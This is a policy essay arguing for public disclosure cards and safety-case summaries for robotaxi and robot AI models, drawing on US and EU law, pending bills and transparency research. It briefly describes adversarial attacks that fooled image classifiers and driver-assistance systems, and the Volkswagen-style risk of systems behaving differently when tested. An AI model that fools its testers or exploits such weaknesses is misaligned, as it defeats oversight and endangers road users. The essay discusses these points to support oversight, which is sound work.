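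Open models provide evidence for both sides. Researchers used openpilot's published files to help rebuild its network, which showed how much a competitor could learn from weights. That is a good reason to let companies keep theirs secret. Comma.ai and Nvidia can release weights and still make money because comma.ai also sells the device that runs openpilot and Nvidia sells chips to people who develop models. Waymo sells rides, and a competitor with its weights might be able to offer the same rides.

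Crash narratives contain much less for a rival to copy. Knowing that a car mounted a kerb at 8 mph, for example, would probably not help a rival build anything. Waymo and several large carmakers already let the public read nearly all of their narratives.

The wider argument about investment is hard to test, because nobody can count the companies that would have entered a market under different rules. Still, California has published collision reports for years and remains one of the main places where companies test and deploy automated vehicles. Medical device makers keep applying to the FDA even though it posts a summary for almost every AI-enabled device it clears. These examples suggest that companies will accept the publication of some results to enter a valuable market, but they don't show that companies would accept publication of everything in the regulator's file.

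### Misleading comparisons

Companies also worry that the public will misread their data. Raw crash counts favour companies that drive little or collect little data. Journalists may quote the most alarming narrative out of hundreds, and a careful company may lose customers to a more secretive one.

Redaction can make these problems worse. While the narratives of Tesla's robotaxi crashes were redacted, readers knew how many crashes had occurred but not how. When Tesla released them, its record looked better in some respects.

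A secretive company's advantage also comes from unequal disclosure. Waymo's narratives can generate bad publicity that Tesla avoids by redacting reports on its customers' cars. If both companies published the same facts, neither would have this advantage.

Tesla's marketing further weakens its argument. The company has already invited the public to compare by advertising its cars as several times safer. Tesla's comparison was misleading, and disclosure helped to correct it, because critics found its main faults by examining Tesla's method and the federal data.

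### Help for attackers

A person who knows how a driving system works may find it easier to make it fail. An attacker with a copy of the weights can practise in private, as often as they like, without going near a car. Developers can't always fix a weakness quickly, because retraining and retesting a network takes time. A public list of situations that a robotaxi handles badly could be dangerous if the cars are on the road before those weaknesses are fixed.

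Keeping a model secret only partly protects it from attack. In 2017 Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked an online image classifier without knowing its structure or training data. They used its answers to train a substitute, and the original misclassified 84% of the images they had designed to fool the substitute. A moving car is a harder target than an image classifier that anyone can query, but in 2020 researchers from Ben-Gurion University got driver assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye to react to projected images of objects that weren't there, without access to either company's model.

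Attackers can sometimes get the software as well, as Keen Security Lab and the Berlin researchers did with Tesla's. Both teams needed physical access and considerable skill, so secrecy makes attacks slower and harder, but security engineers have long advised against relying on it alone. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

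The security argument is therefore strong for weights, code and unfixed weaknesses. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the developer time to fix it, commonly 90 days, before publishing. The argument is weak for sensor types and most crash narratives. An attacker can see the cameras and lidar on the car, and anyone who witnessed the Tesla hitting the metal chain in Austin knew as much about that weakness as a reader of the report.

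### Constitutional limits on forced publication

Any US law requiring companies to publish more would have to comply with two parts of the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can be property. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies speak.

The main case on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides. It sued when a new law let the EPA publish such data. The ruling depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each study. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide law guaranteed secrecy for trade secrets, so publishing a study submitted in that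 period could be a taking of Monsanto's property. From 1978 companies knew that the EPA could publish safety data, so Monsanto had no claim for studies it submitted after that. Even where there was a taking, the normal remedy was compensation, and Monsanto couldn't block publication.

The timing of notice also matters for driving software. NHTSA has accepted filings under Part 512 for years, and Tesla relies on the agency's past assurances in its letters. A law that opened those existing files would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one that notified companies of publication before they filed.

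In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts disclosure requirement even though it applied only prospectively. Tobacco companies had to list the ingredients of each brand, and the state planned to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. According to the lead opinion, *Monsanto* was different because pesticide makers had received a valuable registration in exchange for their data, while Massachusetts offered cigarette makers only the chance to keep selling a legal product. The opinion also expressed doubt that publishing every ingredient would do much for public health.

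A carmaker could use the same argument against a federal rule, because under self-certification NHTSA doesn't issue an approval that it could offer in exchange for data. California does issue permits to robotaxi companies, and the FAA certifies aircraft. The Supreme Court sharpened this distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that permission to sell raisins is not a special government benefit. But it described *Monsanto*, which concerned pesticides, as a case about safety information on hazardous products, and driverless cars are closer to that category than raisins are.

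A publication rule is also easier to defend when the information is clearly connected to safety and publishing it doesn't destroy a valuable secret. A rule requiring a company to disclose that its system uses cameras but not lidar would be far easier to defend on these grounds than one requiring a complete training recipe.

The most helpful free-speech precedent for disclosure laws is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to include factual, uncontroversial information in an advertisement, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In 2014 a federal appeals court used *Zauderer* to uphold labels showing which country meat came from. The following year the same court rejected a rule that made companies say their products had not been "found to be 'conflict free'" (free of minerals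 that finance armed groups), because the judges saw a moral judgement in that phrase.

Disclosing most facts about a driving system would resemble the meat label. Whether a car has lidar, which software version it runs and how many miles the fleet has driven are matters of fact. A statement that a car is "not proven safe" would be closer to the minerals case, because experts disagree about what counts as proof.

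Companies are now testing these limits in challenges to AI laws. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued days before the law took effect, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not make a final ruling on either argument. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is to operate aircraft.

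X, Musk's social media company, had more success against an earlier California law, parts of which a federal appeals court blocked in 2024. Those parts required platforms to report how they define categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Defining these categories involves political judgements, unlike reporting a crash count or a list of sensors.

### The EU rulings on clinical reports

In Europe, companies that want to keep medical test results secret have to give much more specific reasons. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) holds clinical study reports, which describe how a company tested a drug and what happened to the patients. These reports can be thousands of pages long and expensive to produce. Both researchers and competitors request them.

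On 22 January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases about such documents. PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep a report on its Duchenne drug Translarna secret. MSD Animal Health and Intervet objected to the release of toxicology studies on Bravecto, which protects dogs from fleas and ticks. In both cases the EMA had agreed to remove some details but wanted to release the rest.

The companies argued that the law should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. The Advocate General, a senior adviser to the court, agreed, but the judges did not. They held that a company must explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm its commercial interests, and that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data was not enough.

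PTC's drug treats the same disease as the one in *Seife v. FDA*, although the two cases concerned different documents and the FDA had also released part of its file. The clearest difference is that a court applying *Argus Leader* first asks whether a company keeps the information private, which the company controls, while the European judges began by asking what harm would follow from publishing each passage. Under their approach, a claim that an "entirety" of 21 answers is confidential would probably fail unless the company could justify it passage by passage.

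The drug rulings don't directly help anyone who wants RDW's tests of Tesla's system, because they interpret the law on access to documents held by EU institutions, and Dutch law governs the records of RDW, a national authority. But the rulings do weaken the general argument that test results must stay secret because they are commercially valuable. A clinical report can help a rival get its own drug approved, a far more direct benefit than a carmaker would get from learning how often a Tesla failed to stop for pedestrians.

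## What a mandatory disclosure rule would contain

None of the existing systems of regulation routinely gives outsiders both the kind of model in a machine and the results of its tests.

| Field | Review before use? | Who sees the design? | Model type public? | Test results public? | Who verifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US road vehicles | No federal review; California requires permits for automated vehicles | NHTSA, if it asks | No field on the crash form | Only if the company chooses | NHTSA, when it audits or investigates |
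| European vehicle approval | Yes | Approval authority and its testing body | Not required | No, though an authority may publish totals | Approval authority and its testing body |
| Aviation | Yes | FAA or EASA | Sometimes, in a special condition | Rarely before an accident | The regulator, or company staff acting for the FAA; investigators after an accident |
| US medical devices | Yes | FDA | Sometimes, often in vague terms | Often, in part | FDA staff review tests that companies run |
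| Factory and home robots | US: no. EU from January 2027: usually by the manufacturer itself | US: nobody outside by default. EU: national authorities on request | Not required | Not required | Mostly the manufacturer; authorities usually step in after a problem |

The FDA's approach comes closest to a mandatory disclosure rule. Its summaries show that a company can publish test results while the regulator keeps the full file. A rule for vehicles and robots could start from this approach, but lawmakers would have to decide how much companies must publish, who checks it and when.

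### A public card for each version

The simplest design is a short public card, like the model card in the FDA's draft guidance. A company would file one for each version it deploys, listing the kind of model, the sensors, the independent safety checks, the operating conditions and the main test results. The weights, code and training details would stay private.

A company could get around a disclosure rule with vague wording, such as listing a car's safety check as an "AI-based validation layer." There would be less room for this if companies had to answer fixed questions, such as whether the check has its own sensors and whether it can stop the car for an object that the main model missed.

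A company could also give the same name to very different releases, as Tesla has done with Full Self-Driving. The rule could require companies to give each release its own identification number and to include that number in every report of a crash involving that release. A reader could then match a crash to a card.

### A published summary of the safety case

A card has no room for the argument that a system is safe. Under a second design, the regulator holds the full safety case and the public gets a summary.

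The usual reference for a full safety case is UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon professor who criticised Tesla's figures, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address, such as sensor faults, machine learning, maintenance and road users who break the rules. For each topic, the developer has to argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable, or explain why the topic doesn't apply. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles.

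One of its most useful tools for outsiders is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the product is in use. Suppose a company claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses. It would count every time a car moved while a bus's stop arm was out, and decide in advance how many times would disprove the claim. With a strict limit, Waymo's claim would have failed on 22 September 2025, eleven weeks before the company filed its recall report.

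A public summary could list the main claims, the limit the company set for each, the measured result and any breaches. The regulator would keep the detailed hazard analysis confidential because it could help a competitor or an attacker.

The obvious way to evade a disclosure rule is to publish safety claims without the evidence for them. US companies already do something similar in voluntary safety self-assessments. NHTSA has encouraged these for nearly a decade, and companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). NHTSA neither approves the assessments nor comments on them.

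California has adopted half of this design. Its April 2026 rules require a company to have a safety case covering at least 14 areas to get a permit, and the DMV evaluates the safety case. A draft of the rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists "artificial intelligence safety" among the subjects the case must cover. Some commenters objected that the DMV was asking for more than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the DMV kept the requirement.

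Covington mentions no duty to publish a summary. The DMV must give public notice before it grants a deployment permit, which would be a natural time to publish a summary. Outsiders would also need to know what standard the DMV applied, because the rules forbid an "unreasonable risk" without defining it.

### Assessors, researchers and delayed release

An independent assessor can examine everything under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion. This protects nearly all of a company's secrets, but the public has to trust the assessor. A company that picks and pays its own assessor can look for a lenient one, or limit the job to checking paperwork. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessor and requiring a public statement of which version of the system the assessor examined, what the examination covered, and where the assessor and company disagreed. California's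 DMV can already consult outside experts and plans to bind them to secrecy by contract.

Vetted researchers could investigate questions that neither the company nor the regulator thought to ask. The EU's Digital Services Act has a scheme of this kind for large online platforms. Researchers apply to a national authority and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and have a plan for protecting the data. The platform can object to protect security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

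For a robotaxi, a researcher might replay crash recordings through the model at a secure site, change the lighting, and check whether it still detects pedestrians. A company could undermine this test by choosing the recordings or by demanding approval before publication. The regulator should therefore choose the recordings, and the company should get a fixed period to fix security weaknesses but no veto over the findings.

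Delayed release suits detailed design files. If Tesla had to publish a file two years after it first deployed each version, researchers could compare its old modular software with the end-to-end network that replaced it, and competitors would gain less from the older design. The two years should run from first deployment, because otherwise a company could avoid publishing the file by keeping a version in use on a few cars. Delay would not suit crash facts. Cruise's first report of a crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company lost its funding 14 months after that crash. Under a two-year delay, the facts would have been published only after its robotaxi business had ended.

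### The bills in Congress and the states

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, the main federal proposal for driverless cars, would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case for each version of its automated driving system, but it has no provision for publishing these safety cases. Representative Bob Latta introduced the bill in February. Each safety case would describe "each hardware and software element", the sensors, the backups, the hazard analysis and the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable performance. That would cover most of the architecture and much of the testing, but NHTSA would get the safety case only on request. Smart Cities Dive reported that a lawyer at Sidley read an earlier draft as letting manufacturers certify their own safety cases.

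The bill would also replace the Standing General Order for automated driving systems with a national crash database. For five years, outsiders would get quarterly mileage figures, which NHTSA has declined to collect under the order. But they could wait longer for reports of serious crashes. Companies must now report these within five days of learning of them, and the bill would extend the deadline to 30 days after the crash or ten days after the company learns of it, whichever is later. The bill's minimum list of crash details also omits the software version, and companies could still claim confidentiality under Part 512.

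States could no longer require their own reports on these crashes. California could apparently still collect reports on cars that get stuck, since those incidents aren't crashes.

An industry group representing Waymo and carmakers pushed for the bill, and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). In testimony on the draft, the Center for Auto Safety (2026) objected to the "elimination of accountability to state and local governments". A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February. In May, Latta tried to add it to a broader vehicle bill, but committee members wanted more work on the wording, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp*.

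A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, write that manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. The bill would also write crash reporting for such trucks into law. They mention no duty to publish the safety case. Despite the article's title, only a House committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2.

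The full House never voted on the BUILD Act and probably won't before the new Congress, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026), a post for an advocacy group that opposes the bill. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The truck provisions have the better chance of returning, because Rick Larsen, who is due to chair the transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Larsen was resisting calls for a different bill in mid-November.

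State bills on automated vehicles have mostly concerned matters other than disclosure. In June 2026 Venable listed California bills on emergency response and insurance, bills in New Jersey, Illinois and the District of Columbia to authorise automated vehicles, and a Colorado bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required a human driver in some heavy vehicles. As Venable describes them, none was about publishing the kind of model used or the model's test results.

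NHTSA could make some progress without a new law. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July that the agency wants to define the skills an automated vehicle must have, with tests to measure them, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal carried the interview). Morrison wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. Results on such tests would be easy to put on a card and compare between companies. If NHTSA announced in advance that it would publish the results, companies would have a weaker case for secrecy.

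### Whether frontier AI laws reach cars and robots

Recent laws on the most powerful AI models mostly don't cover vehicle and robot makers, so they probably won't provide much information about driving models. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the model must be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Tesla's driving network controls steering and acceleration, and Figure's Helix moves a robot. Neither seems general enough to qualify, however much computing power went into training it.

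New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, targets the same kind of developer. Its main duties, like the heaviest ones in SB 53, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 applies to Google as the developer of Gemini, which Waymo used to train its vision-language model. But the safety framework Google must publish concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A collision between a robotaxi and one cyclist falls far below that threshold. Google could therefore publish a complete framework without describing the AI that drives a Waymo.

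H.R. 8094, a House bill on foundation model transparency, has a similar focus. It would help a rider only if its duties still applied when companies built a foundation model into their products. Like the vehicle bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Whether disclosure duties change what companies do

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways a disclosure law can achieve very little. It covers rules on training data for generative AI, but the same problems could easily affect a rule for cars.

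A disclosure rule can have a specification gap, which means it requires information that can't serve its stated goal. For instance, a city can't use a summary of training data to judge how well a robotaxi drives in snow. Lawmakers should therefore identify the questions outsiders have, then require the information that answers them.

The next problem is enforcement. Shen and colleagues point out that US regulators barely check food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's law on training data doesn't name an agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A large developer may find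 paying that cheaper than the copyright lawsuit an honest disclosure could bring.

A regulator can check a disclosure about how a car behaves by driving the car past a parked school bus and watching what happens, whereas nobody can reliably tell from a finished language model whether its maker described the training data truthfully. The check has to include ordinary roads, because a car can be built to behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions in normal driving and comparing them with the public legal limits.

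Even accurate information may not lead to safer products. Shen and colleagues give the example of sesame, an allergen. After the US made labelling mandatory, companies listed sesame in more foods because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for omitting it. A robotaxi company could similarly protect itself by listing every kind of bad weather as a "known limitation". Riders also can't switch to a safer robotaxi service if their city has only one. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for people who can interpret them for everyone else, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits. For vehicles, I think insurers and city officials belong on that list too.

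Public scoring is a milder way to put pressure on companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals its data sources. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025.

The rise in scores in 2024 shows that asking companies for information can work. The researchers had companies fill in reports that year, and each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because that edition used different indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained among the top three.

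Wan and colleagues also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. A public ranking of robotaxi companies would probably have a similar effect. It might embarrass the most secretive companies into publishing something without giving any of them a reason to keep publishing when the information makes them look bad. Only a legal duty to disclose, with someone checking the answers, could give them that reason.

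A card would also need to include enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and the extent to which the test material overlapped with the training data. Companies in the index often published test results without that detail, and none adequately disclosed the overlap. A robotaxi tested at the same junctions it trained on could score very well and still fail at a new one.

### A sample card

Larkway is an invented company with 240 robotaxis in an invented city. The table shows its card for version 4.2, which entered service on 1 March 2027, and the new card it had to file for version 5.0.

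| Line | Version 4.2, card updated 1 June 2027 | Version 5.0, filed 14 June 2027 | Could Larkway reasonably contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | Separate perception, prediction and planning networks | One end-to-end network that still produces a list of objects | No, at this level of detail |
| Outside model used | None | Vision-language model from a supplier | Supplier's name only |
| Sensors | 9 cameras, 4 radars, 1 lidar | No change | No |
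| Independent safety check | Fixed rules with their own radar; can brake but not steer | Same rules, now using the main network's list of objects | Exact braking thresholds only |
| Operating conditions | City streets up to 45 mph; no snow | No change | No |
| Remote staff | Can advise the car but not drive it | Can drive it at up to 5 mph | No |
| Training data | Human driving in three cities | Same, plus simulated driving | **Yes**, if the rule asks for amounts or methods |
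| Simulation tests | Failed 31 of 12,000 scenarios | Failed 19 of the same 12,000; 12 of these are new failures | Full scenarios, but not the counts |
| Overlap with training data | None of the test junctions | None of the test junctions | No |
| Who tested it | Larkway; an assessor repeated 600 scenarios | Larkway; assessor's check due in 30 days | No |
| Driverless miles | 3.3 million | 0 | No |
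| Injury crashes | 3, whoever was at fault | 0 | No, but it can add an explanation |
| Known weaknesses | Stops for steam from manholes | Slow to respond to hand signals | **Yes**, for up to 90 days if an attacker could exploit it |

Larkway would have to file a new card because it changed the kind of model, brought in an outside model, gave remote staff more control and altered the safety check. A corrected map would need only an entry in a public release log. If Larkway retrained the same network, it would have to file a new card only if results on the fixed scenarios changed by more than a set margin.

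Covington reports that California already requires a company to modify its permit for seven kinds of change, ranging from a different level of automation to different days of operation. A disclosure rule should explicitly require a filing when the model changes, since a company can replace the whole network while its cars keep driving the same streets at the same hours.

An engineer reading the new card would probably notice the change to the safety check. In version 4.2 the check had its own radar and could react to a pedestrian the main network had missed. In version 5.0 it depends on the main network's list of objects, so one mistake by the network could cause both to fail. Larkway could truthfully advertise that its safety rules hadn't changed, even though the check's input had.

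The test results also need a second look, because the total number of failures doesn't show which scenarios failed. Version 5.0 failed 19 scenarios, down from 31 for version 4.2. It fixed 24 of the old failures but failed 12 scenarios that version 4.2 had passed. If those 12 all involve school buses, the city should hear about it before the cars go out.

Larkway's strongest case for secrecy is for the training data and any exploitable weakness. Larkway could leave a contested detail off the card while the regulator considered its claim. But the regulator should have a firm deadline, perhaps 30 days, instead of NHTSA's open-ended "reasonable period".

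### Objections

Companies will object to the cost, but a careful developer needs most of the information on a card anyway, and California already requires a far longer safety case. If a card took 80 hours of work at $150 an hour, it would cost $12,000, or $50 for each of Larkway's cars. Making companies wait for approval before every update could do much more harm, because they might postpone a fix that would prevent crashes. The rule should therefore let companies file on the day of release and have the regulator check afterwards.

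Critics may also expect a box-ticking exercise, and the voluntary self-assessments and food labels suggest they are right to worry. A company can fill in every line and still have a dangerous car. Random checks would help, as would penalties large enough to matter to a company like Tesla or Waymo. The rule should also put one agency in charge and give it the staff to repeat some of the tests. If the agency can't afford that, I think the card should be short enough for someone to check.

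Every car on a public road should have a card, whatever the size of the company behind it, because a small company's car can kill someone as easily as a large company's. Small firms have fewer people to do the paperwork, and Shen and colleagues warn against burdening them while large companies carry on as before. Regulators could therefore ask small fleets for less supporting evidence and supply a free template. But size doesn't seem to decide how open a company can be. Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google or Meta, scored well above them in the 2025 index, and comma.ai publishes its code and weights.

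The hardest objection to answer is that frequent updates will leave the information out of date. Showing the version number on a screen in the car would let a rider find the right card, and a new filing for each major change would keep the description current. But the road record restarts at zero with every major version, so the card will contain the least evidence about safety when passengers first ride with the new model.
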